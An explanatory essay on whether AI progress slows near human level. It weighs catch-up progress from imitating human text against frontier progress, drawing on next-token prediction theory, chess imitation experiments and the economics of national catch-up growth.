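# Does AI Progress Slow Down After Reaching Human Level? Copying Human Skill Versus Going Beyond It

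## Why might AI progress slow down near human level?

Most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are large language models, programs that learn from a vast amount of human writing to produce text or computer code. They have improved very fast, perhaps partly because people had already worked out and written down most of what the systems had to learn. Once a system has learned what its human sources know, it must discover new things to keep improving, and that may take longer. Forecasters disagree about whether this will slow AI progress around human level, and by how much.

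The disagreement concerns the difference between catch-up progress, which comes from absorbing skill or knowledge that someone else already has, and frontier progress, which requires finding skill or knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, Newton and Leibniz made frontier progress when they developed calculus, and a student who learns it from a textbook makes catch-up progress.

Whether AI progress slows near human level affects how long the world would have between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The economists Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The argument here needs only a slightly weaker definition, an AI about as capable as a skilled human across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all such work, or on some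 definitions more capable than large organisations of them. Superintelligence could follow AGI closely if progress keeps its pace through the human range, but a slowdown there would give people longer to live with human-level systems and prepare for stronger ones.

### How language models learn

In pre-training, one stage of making a language model, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word slightly more likely. The procedure repeats this over a vast collection of books, articles and web pages. Pre-training is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce examples of behaviour. The model's score measures how well it predicts what a person wrote, so producing a better idea than the writer's would not improve the score.

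Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The system acts and receives a score, and training strengthens behavior that earns a higher score. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, by playing huge numbers of games against itself. In a 2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained that such programs went beyond human play because a game supplies an objective rating of good moves, so the program can learn moves that no person has shown it. Newer language models are pre-trained first and then trained with reinforcement learning.

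### The expectation that AI would pass people quickly

Before language models, many people expected AI to cross the human range quickly. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes a diagram of intelligence that he used in lectures. It starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost on top of each other a little further along, and then continues far to the right, although in everyday life those two seem to mark the ends of the scale. Yudkowsky argues that all human brains have the same parts, so the distance between any two human minds is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged well off to the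 right.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows of a reason why building minds should become sharply harder just after the human level. Difficulty could increase sharply at any level, but the idea that it does so at one specific level deserves little credence without evidence. He also argued that human thinking is unlikely to be near the best possible, because evolution shaped human brains for making bows and arrows and outwitting other humans, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

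The diagram compares brain designs, so using it to predict development time requires a further assumption. If distances on the diagram matched development time, AI would take far less time to get from village idiot to Einstein than from chimpanzee to village idiot. Suppose that GPT-2, OpenAI's barely coherent language model of 2019, matches the chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, its fluent successor of 2023, is somewhere past the village idiot. An artificial Einstein should then have appeared by about 2024, and none did. Matching models to animals is too imprecise to refute the diagram, but the comparison suggests that AI takes longer to cross the human range than the diagram implies.

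The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that Einstein accomplished far more than other leading physicists, even though he was only a little better at seeing deep connections and his brain did not need three times as much training. If so, small gains near the top of the human range could bring large jumps in what an AI can do. This is a reason to expect AI to pass human level quickly, provided that a developer has some way of producing those small gains.

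In a footnote to his report, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from the future telling him that AI engineers took many years to reach the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and then just as many to get from there to modern humans. He writes that he would be shocked, and would then conclude that someone had found a way to match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like a real one, by a method that did not carry over to what modern humans can do. Imitating human writing might be a similar method, one that matches human performance but does not carry over to anything beyond it.

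### Ord's reply and its relatives

Ord makes roughly this point in *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture published in 2024, against the older view that the human level is not special for AI. The game-playing systems of the late 2010s trained to win, a goal that makes no reference to human ability. Language models train on human text, about a trillion words of it by Ord's estimate, so the human level is special for them because it is the level of their data. Training on that text rapidly pulls their abilities up towards the human level, but progress may then stop. Ord allows that they could still surpass people in some respects, since one model can know more subjects than any person and write faster. Without some new approach, though, they might not exceed the best humans in each area. He adds that developers may find new kinds of training that carry on past the human level, but improvement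 might then return to its earlier, slower speed.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had discussed his ideas with Ord, had already set out a more detailed version. He accepts the usual argument that an ability rising quickly towards human level will probably keep rising quickly past it, but not for abilities that a model has by emulating humans. He calls it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range. He expects progress to slow somewhere around peak human performance, and he expects several years of rapid change, rather than weeks or months, before anything much stranger happens.

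Cotton-Barratt's rule has important exceptions. Developers can build software that splits a problem into parts for a model and feeds the results back in, or they can train the model further towards some measure of success. Either might take AI past human level, in which case human level would be a real landmark that AI soon leaves behind. The rule also doesn't cover abilities that are part of the training process itself. A model's knowledge of the law depends on what lawyers have written, but its ability to learn patterns from data does not, so the older argument still applies to that ability. The ceiling is somewhat less firm than the word suggests, because a perfect predictor of human writing would have to model the world that the writing describes, and might hold implicit knowledge that no single author has. Whether real systems come close to this is part of the larger question of whether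 imitators can outperform the people they imitate.

The newest version of the argument concerns the quality of training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can get from human experts or their work. So far, most work on data quality has brought training data closer to this ceiling. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and other companies turn real software into exercises in which an AI must rebuild it. Both methods draw on skill that people already have. Above the ceiling there is no such skill to draw on, so AI systems must use scarce computation to construct better examples than any they have seen.

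Forethought adds a second difficulty, specific to AI research. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design they run on, from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When an AI invents a new technique, it will have no such material to learn from, so it may work less well with its own inventions than with human ones.

Even so, Forethought expects a delay and not a lasting slowdown, because the lack of human examples makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. If successive steps that would have taken twelve, six and three months each take 50% longer, they take eighteen, nine and four and a half months, so progress still accelerates. This outcome is much milder than Ord's kink, but it occurs only if the steps would have been getting shorter anyway.

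### The comparison with growing economies

Economists have long distinguished catch-up growth from innovation-driven growth. In catch-up growth, a less advanced economy absorbs the technology and know-how of the leading ones. Innovation-driven growth takes an economy beyond the existing technological frontier. Oxford professor Carl Benedikt Frey makes this distinction in *How Progress Ends*. His examples of successful catch-up after the Second World War include the Soviet Union and Japan, whose centralised systems were good at mobilising resources.

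Yudkowsky had used the same contrast in 2013 to explain why the most advanced nation does not pull further and further ahead of the rest, even if knowledge breeds more knowledge. He argued that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. He drew no conclusion about whether AI would slow at human level, and he denied that the gap in growth rates shows diminishing returns to technology in general.

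A contributor to an online discussion of machine learning later applied this comparison to AI. The contributor argued that human data gives models a head start, so they should improve rapidly until they catch up with the best humans, and that going further should be harder because it takes more expensive data. But the contributor doubted that this would slow AI much overall, because at about the time AI becomes harder to improve, it will also begin to speed up the growth of data and computing power.

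That doubt concerns the weakest part of the analogy. A country that reaches the frontier has about as many inventors per head as other rich countries, but developers can run many copies of an AI that reaches the frontier and set them to work on AI research. National growth rates can be evidence that copying technology is faster than inventing it when the inventors are people. They are little help in predicting how fast invention goes when the number of inventors can rise tenfold in a year.

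### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the case for a slowdown runs as follows.

1. AI systems owe most of their rise towards human level to the imitation of human work.
2. Human work contains little skill beyond that of the best humans, so imitation alone carries a system to about that level and not far past it.
3. To go further, a system must gain skill that no human example contains, through search, experiment or trial and error.
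4. A given amount of effort, in computation, money and researchers' time, buys less improvement by those means than by imitation.
5. Effort, and the efficiency with which developers use it, do not rise fast enough at that point to make up the difference.

Conclusion: AI progress slows near the level of the best humans.

Someone can accept all of this and still agree with Yudkowsky that minds do not become inherently harder to build above the human level. In this argument, progress slows because AI loses an easy source of skill, and the task itself may get harder smoothly or not at all. His point about unexplained bends therefore does not settle the matter, because Ord and Cotton-Barratt offer an explanation for a bend at human level.

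The claim about imitation fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026, whose skill comes more from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning already supplies much of a system's skill in some field, progress in that field may have passed the point where it slows, or may never slow. Forethought similarly concedes that training data has been approaching the human ceiling in many areas for some time, and that if progress in those areas has not slowed, any slowdown from reaching human level is probably small.

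"Human level" also needs a precise definition. A model trained to predict text by many people will by default write like a mixture of them, and most of them are not the best in their field. Developers can raise the standard by selecting better examples, up to the work of leading experts. A slowdown at the level of an average adult would therefore need an explanation other than copying human skill. A slowdown caused by copying is more likely to appear near the top of the human range, and each field needs to be checked separately.

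### Plateau, kink or no change

A capability curve is a graph of how well the best AI systems perform a kind of task over time. Let *a* be its slope on the way up to human level and *b* its slope afterwards. In a plateau, *b* is close to zero. In a kink, *b* is positive but stays lower than *a*. If *b* equals *a*, progress continued at the same rate after human level. If *b* is greater than *a*, progress sped up, and the argument for a slowdown is wrong for that task.

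The five steps support a kink, but a plateau requires the stronger assumption that developers have no workable way to gain skill beyond human examples. That assumption is already hard to maintain in some fields. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) reports that Ord finds it impressive that an AI disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. But he now emphasizes that the recent leaps have come mostly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and that there is little theory of how a system would reach a superhuman level in other skills. If he is right, progress curves could have different shapes for different tasks.

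It is hard to judge the rate of AI progress from the slope of a graph. A test score in per cent must flatten as it nears 100, however fast the system is improving. If developers increase spending tenfold just as a task gets harder, the curve may look straight even though each dollar buys less improvement. The curve for one training method can also bend while the curve for the best systems does not.

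The last of these has probably happened. In the 2025 interview, Ord told 80,000 Hours that the curve of gains from pre-training already had a kink between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI used ten times as much computation, by most accounts with disappointing results. He conceded that performance is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees. A shortage of good text would explain the disappointing results, but so would the normal relationship between computation and prediction error. By Ord's figures, halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. Error is therefore proportional to computation raised to the power of about −0.05, and a tenfold increase in computation removes only about 11% of it. Returns diminish everywhere on such a curve, with no particular change at human level. Meanwhile, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to letting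 models reason for longer before answering, and the best systems kept improving.

A bend in a curve is therefore weak evidence for the argument until other causes are ruled out, and each step of it needs its own evidence.

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Systems that outperform the people they imitate | Whether imitation really stops near the level of the best humans |
| Growth of nations, firms' costs of copying inventions, costs of copying AI models | Whether effort buys less at the frontier than in catching up |
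| Chess programs, which owed their strength mainly to search | Whether curves bend near human level even without a loss of human examples |
| Go programs trained with and without human games | How far imitation goes, and what it costs to go beyond it |
| Training on checked answers, and fields where checks are slow | How costly it is to gain skill that no human example contains |
| Results in mathematics and general measures of ability | Whether progress has in fact slowed near expert level |
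| Estimates of how far AI can speed up AI research | Whether rising effort makes up for the loss of human examples |

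## Can a system trained to imitate people become better than they are?

The argument for a slowdown assumes that imitation gets a system to about the level of the best humans, but not far past it. Whether that is true depends first on what the training rewards.

### What next-word training rewards

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After any stretch of text, a model assigns a probability *q*(*y*) to each token *y* that could come next. The model's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token the writer used. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average loss.

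Suppose that people who have written the text so far go on to write *y* in a fraction *p*(*y*) of cases. The average loss is then the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The divergence D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities, *q*, are from the human ones, *p*. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every continuation the probability with which people write it.

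Suppose that 40% of the people who answer a question in writing get it right, and the other 60% all make the same mistake. The best possible predictor gives the right answer a probability of 40%, and its average loss is 0.97 bits. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% would be far more useful, but its average loss would be 3.99 bits, and further training would pull it back towards 40%. If the text shows that its author is a professor of the subject, a good predictor raises the probability of the right answer, but only to the rate at which professors get it right.

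*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) applies this to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Suppose a model contained the solution, and a user asked it to continue the words "The solution to alignment is:". Printing the solution would be a bad prediction, because people who write about the problem say that nobody has solved it. Presenting the text as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, since a page on today's internet that begins that way is probably fiction or a discussion of how to prompt AI. A model that had become cleverer than the people who wrote its training data might even lose the extra ability with more training, as it fitted the data more closely, much as children who say "goed" later learn to say "went".

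Language models became better than people at predicting the next token years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and even a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 beat every one of them. Seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so part of it came from the odd way that models split words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead may come from stored general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. GPT-3 was much worse than an educated adult at most intellectual work, so a model can predict text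 better than people do without giving better answers.

### The ideal predictor and the real ones

People who discuss the limit of prediction often mean different things by it. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes the true distribution of human writing, the best model anyone could train on existing text, and the models developers actually have.

He imagines the true distribution as covering what people have written and what they would have written in slightly different worlds, including worlds a little way into the future. A machine that gave access to this distribution would be very powerful, and could probably tell which hypothetical scientific theories are plausible continuations of current research.

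The best model that could be trained would be limited to existing text, a network of feasible size and a finite amount of computing, which Cotton-Barratt suggests could be all the world's computers for a year. It would probably predict human psychology very well, but its predictions would remain uncertain for anything that people had described only a handful of times or had described badly. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* makes the same point about causes. Many explanations fit the same text, and scientists run experiments because they often cannot tell from observation alone which explanation is right.

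Actual models have seen less text and fit it less well. Cotton-Barratt compares them to a drunk version of the best trainable model, with newer ones a little more sober. He illustrates the difference between the ideal model and the best trainable one with the problem of finding the remainder after dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit number. The true distribution would usually contain the right answer, since someone who writes out such a calculation has probably used a computer. A trained network would almost always get it wrong, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token.

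The most impressive abilities that people attribute to perfect prediction would require a model to match the true distribution, which no training run achieves. Better pre-training moves models towards the best model that training can produce, and there is less left to gain as they get close.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky disputes that human writing sets a ceiling. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. If a list gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, its author only had to multiply, but a predictor must factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a paper by recording what happened, while a predictor has to work it out in advance. Predicting exactly which mistake someone will make also takes more insight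 than making it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. A doctor's report describes a patient's confusion and tremors, then comes to the level of ammonia in the blood. A model predicting the next word assigns a probability of 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to everything else. The word is "normal", so the loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if it had been "elevated". Training then slightly strengthens whatever in the network favoured "normal". Over enough reports, this rewards a better understanding of disease, even if the doctors who wrote them understood little.

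Another page of the supplement, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws of planetary motion. A model predicting his next entry would do better if it had found those laws. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses games between copies of the chess program Stockfish, which people have typed up and posted online. A model would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict those moves perfectly.

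Commenters on Cotton-Barratt's post raised the same objection. One noted that the accuracy of a network trained on a weather station's output has nothing to do with how well people forecast that output. The same is true of server logs and gene sequences. Another said that Yudkowsky was basically right and that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, although it was hard to say how such an ability would show itself. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had claimed only that the trend bends near human level, not that larger language models would do nothing superhuman.

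Training a system to predict certainly doesn't limit it to human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) observes that human brains also predict their next input, and brains have produced all of science. But a network can learn something very different from what its task rewards. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a system trained on the game would win only a third of the time. The list of primes is much like this. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so the networks found some other way to predict even in a case very close to Brahe's.

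A second criticism concerns where a model's useful thinking comes from. A developer could test this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, either directly or by predicting the reasoning of a person trying to work it out. If the written-out reasoning gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and will be about as good as those steps. The critic who proposed this test expected each method to do better in some respects. He also agreed with Yudkowsky about the far limit, but thought AI would transform the world long before reaching it.

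The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky is right that training keeps rewarding improvement above the human level, and AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 restatement of his case, likewise claims only that there is no clear ceiling. The slowdown argument doesn't require a ceiling, only that learning from records takes longer than learning from explanations, which seems likely. A physics textbook gives a model Newton's laws with worked examples, while Brahe's journal gives it columns of positions. What a model learns from records is also easiest to elicit as a record. It might predict the results section of a paper about an experiment nobody has run, but asking it for a new theory still prompts it to produce the kind of text people write about theories.

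### Beating every player in the training data

A system trained to imitate can also surpass its sources without deep insight into the world. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess. The models received the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. (These are Glicko-2 ratings. As with Elo ratings, the difference between two players' ratings implies an expected score between them.) Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three reduced strengths.

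The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The researchers' estimate for the first model was closer to 1450, which is 450 points above the best players it learned from and implies that it would score about 93% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a program draws each move with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it learned from at a temperature of 1, provided that all the players contribute equally to every position. Its play is then an average of theirs, so its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a temperature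 near 0, the model in effect plays the move that wins a vote among the players.

Voting works here because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Voting also requires variety in the players' moves. In common positions, the researchers found the least variety in the games of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not differ from a 2000 player in the same way. If so, the 2000 player has skills that a vote among 1500 players would not reveal.

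A rating of 1500 is well within the human range, so these models surpassed the people they copied but did not come close to good human players. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

How much a model can gain by imitating many people depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 writers answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority of 11 such writers would be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of all 101 about 98%. A model that learned from all of them and always gave the majority's answer would also be right about 98% of the time, although each writer is right only 60% of the time.

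Now suppose that they all learned from one textbook, which is right on 70% of the questions. On each question, a writer has a 75% chance of giving the textbook's answer and otherwise gives the opposite one. Each writer is still right 60% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. But the majority now almost always agrees with the textbook, because voting cancels out the writers' individual mistakes but not the ones they learned from the book. The majority is therefore right only about 70% of the time, and adding more writers would not improve that.

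*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in imitation learning generally. Most work in the field assumes that the demonstrators are nearly optimal, and a method that doesn't account for their mistakes will copy those mistakes. The problem is worst at the frontier of a subject, where even the best people share the same ignorance, so there is no correct majority answer to learn from.

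Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested how well a model can perform when its sources know different things. They created a large set of linked facts about fictional people and places, so that prior knowledge couldn't help, and trained models on text by simulated experts. In one experiment, each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its likeliest answer. Most of what it read was false, but the false answers were scattered, so the true one was usually the most common. When the model instead sampled answers according to their probabilities (a temperature of 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

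Specialisation can overcome shared errors too. In another experiment, each expert was reliable on only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model can learn the law correctly from the web even though the web is full of popular misconceptions about it.

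The hardest test used questions whose answers no expert knew. One expert might know where a person was born and another which language people speak there, and the model had to name the language of the person's birthplace. It got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Combining scattered knowledge is a modest form of frontier progress, since the conclusion may be new to everyone. AGI Friday describes the AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem as a connection of this sort, which applied an idea from a different subfield. Modern models also learn by reinforcement, though, so the solution can't be credited to imitation alone. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which a system would need when there is no existing knowledge to combine.

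### Diminishing returns to more human text

The economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib in November 2024 that adding more training text brings rapidly diminishing returns. He reasoned that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks knows a good deal of economics, and that a hundred more would probably not even double that knowledge. He cited an early Bloomberg report of disappointing results from GPT-4.5, then known as Orion.

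The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that developers already knew the power laws behind these diminishing returns and used them to plan their models. Only results worse than those laws predicted would be news, and the press reports were too vague to show any. The training run might have gone wrong or used too little extra computation, or the model might have predicted text as well as expected without becoming more useful. Gwern also said that text had not run out, because developers had reported training on a few million books, while Google Books held the equivalent of a few hundred million.

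The most important possibility for the slowdown argument is that a model could predict better without becoming more useful. Gwern observed that earlier models had become more intelligent in close proportion to how well they predicted text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues that this link is likely to weaken, because past some point better prediction mostly means a better model of people's mistakes. Loss could then keep falling smoothly while useful skill improved more slowly, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against a slowdown in skill.

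Developers kept making models larger after 2024. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that the largest practical models grew from about 2 trillion weights in 2025 to about 20 trillion in 2026. But developers expanded reinforcement learning at the same time, so we can't tell from the progress since then how much models would still have improved from human text alone.

### Breadth, speed and consistency

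We can expect imitation to give a system the superhuman breadth and speed that Ord allows for. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that discusses cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, and no single author of its training text could do that. On speed, Yudkowsky notes that a model has a fixed number of steps to predict each token of text that its author may have polished for days. Cotton-Barratt thinks speed alone could transform the world, even if the quality of each piece of work stayed at human level.

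Consistency may be the most underrated advantage, because small differences in reliability compound. If a task has 50 steps and one slip ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 98% of the time finishes correctly in 36% of attempts. At 99.8% per step, the figure is 90%. A system that worked as people do but without their slips could complete long tasks that very few people could, even if it had no ideas that were new to them.

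But a system trained to imitate people can't be relied on to gain an ability that none of them has, or to correct a mistake that they all make. Records of the world may be an exception, though it is still unclear how much models can learn from them. Imitation can therefore probably make a system somewhat better than the best individual, with a larger lead in long, careful work than in work that depends on one new idea.

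## How much faster do countries grow by copying than by inventing?

At their fastest, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China grew roughly 6 to 8% a year per person. The United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for more than a century, has averaged about 2%. On those figures, a country that can copy grows three or four times as fast as one that has to invent. The ratio probably overstates how fast copying alone makes a country grow, because much of the growth came from building factories and roads. It also includes only countries that succeeded, and most poor countries have not caught up.

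### The advantage of starting late

Economists usually trace the idea that backwardness can be an advantage to Gerschenkron's essay on European industrialisation in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that late industrialisers differed from England in the speed of their growth, among other things. A latecomer could borrow machines and methods that the leaders had already developed.

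Borrowing took more than access to the machines. Fishlow (2003) explains in *Alexander Gerschenkron* that latecomers lacked the capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs that England had, and had to find substitutes. Germany used large banks to finance industry, and Russia, which was further behind, used the state. Fishlow also mentions limits of Gerschenkron's theory, including that it pays too little attention to the groups competing to control the state, and that it concentrates on successes although many countries have failed to develop.

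### A model of catching up

The standard mathematical version comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Their model has two levels of technology. *T* is the best that anyone knows how to use, and *A* is what the country actually uses. The frontier *T* grows at a constant rate λ, and the country closes part of the gap each year:

dA/dt = φ(h) × (T − A)

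Here *h* is the education of the people who decide whether to adopt new methods, and φ(h) is the speed of adoption, which rises with education. (Nelson and Phelps had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier.) Dividing by *A* gives the country's growth rate:

growth = φ(h) × (T/A − 1)

The further behind the country is, the larger *T*/*A* is and the faster the country grows. As it catches up, its growth rate falls to λ. The country then keeps pace with the frontier without reaching it, with *A* staying at φ/(φ + λ) of *T*.

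Suppose the frontier advances 2% a year, φ is also 2%, and a country starts with technology at 20% of the frontier level. Then T/A is 5, so the country grows at 0.02 × (5 − 1), or 8% a year.

| Years since start | Technology as a share of the frontier | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 30% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 37% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 41% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 46% | 2.4% |
| Long run | 50% | 2.0% |

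Growth falls smoothly, and most of the fall comes early. It has halved by the time the country is a third of the way to the frontier, after about 15 years. Better education would raise the level at which the country settles (to two thirds of the frontier if φ were 4%), but its long-run growth would still be 2%. The country in this model never invents anything, but other countries keep supplying it with new things to copy.

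### What happened in East Asia

The table below shows growth in income per person. The figures for 1985 to 2005 come from *Real per capita GDP growth rates, by selected region/country/economy* in Science and Engineering Indicators. Those for 2016 to 2024 are World Bank data cited in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). The rates for Japan come from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates.

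| Economy | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 8% (1950–73) | about 2.3% (1973–98) |
| South Korea | 7.8% (1985–95) | 3.7% (1995–2005) |
| Taiwan | 5.1% (1985–95) | 3.7% (1995–2005) |
| China | 6.8% (1995–2005) | 5.3% (2016–24) |
| United States | 1.7% (1985–95) | 1.9% (2016–24) |

Taiwan's fastest decades came before 1985, so the table understates how much it slowed. Official statistics for China show faster growth than other estimates do. China's total output grew by more than 10% in 2010 but by only 6.9% in 2015, which Lee (2016) notes was the lowest rate since 1990.

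Comparing these countries by calendar year makes them look more different than they were. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2023) instead compares them from the year each had an income of about $2,800 per person, in 2017 dollars. China reached that level in 1995 and Japan in about 1950. Twenty-five years after reaching it, China, Japan and Taiwan had nearly the same income per person, and South Korea's was somewhat higher. China's income per person rose from 6.6% of the American level in 1995 to 25% in 2019, so it grew almost 6% a year faster than America's.

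The three economists then fitted a simple catch-up model to each economy. In the model, each economy has its own productivity ceiling relative to the American level, and its distance from that ceiling (in logarithms) shrinks by a fixed fraction every year. That fraction is 17% for Japan, 10% for South Korea, 8% for China and 6% for Taiwan. The model fits the first 25 years in each country well but later years less closely, for example during Japan's asset bubble of the late 1980s.

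The ceilings are all well below the American level. Japan's income per person seems to have settled at about 60% of America's, and the model predicts that China's will level off at about 44%. A good fit doesn't explain why growth slowed, because the model assumes slowing. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say they are agnostic about the mechanism.

Real slowdowns have also been less smooth than the model predicts. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, looked for countries where income per person had grown by an average of at least 3.5% a year over seven years, and where that rate then dropped by at least two percentage points over the next seven. In their earlier data, growth fell from 5.6% to 2.1% on average. The risk of a slowdown was highest when a country's income was about three quarters of the leader's, which fits the idea that growth slows as a country approaches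 the frontier. But many countries slowed in two steps. Japan slowed in the early 1970s and again in the early 1990s, and South Korea around 1989 and around the financial crisis of 1997.

This is weak evidence of a sharp kink. Comparing successive seven-year averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline, and even the smooth path in the worked example shows a fall of 1.8 points by that measure, almost enough to count. Regression to the mean is another problem, because very fast growth is unusual and slower growth tends to follow it whether or not a country is near the frontier. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers have argued that episodes of very fast growth often end abruptly.

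Nobody has been good at predicting when growth will slow. Equitable Growth's *In Which I Once Again Bet on a Substantial Growth Slowdown* renewed a prediction about China that had already been wrong four times in a row.

### How much of the growth was copying?

Noahpinion's *Is China's catch-up growth over?* gives two reasons why fast growth ends. The first is that copying is easier than inventing, so growth slows when there is less to copy. The second is that each new road or machine adds less output than the last, while the total cost of maintenance keeps rising. This would slow growth even if a country never ran out of technology to copy.

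Growth accounting estimates how much of a country's growth came from more capital and labour, and attributes the rest to technical progress. The results that Kim and Lau obtained this way, which *Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces, cast some doubt on the idea that East Asian countries grew quickly by copying technology. South Korea's total output grew by 8.6% a year from 1960 to 1990, but technical progress accounted for only 14% of that, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. It contributed about 1.3 points in Taiwan and 1.5 in the United States. Its contribution was larger than in the United States in three economies, Singapore (about 2.0 points), Hong Kong (2.7) and Japan (3.1).

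On those accounts, South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly mainly because they invested so much. I would not read them that literally, because a factory that imports a modern machine is copying technology, but the accounts record the machine as capital. Using the same kind of exercise for China, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues get nearly the opposite result, attributing 75% of its growth between 1995 and 2019 to productivity. Copying is probably still faster than inventing, but the gap between 8% and 2% doesn't measure how much faster.

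### Why many countries never catch up

For most of modern history, the poorest countries did not grow fastest, so being behind is not enough to produce fast growth. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. According to the World Bank's *Growth in Middle-Income Countries*, only 34 middle-income economies have become high-income since the 1990s, and 108 were still middle-income at the end of 2023.

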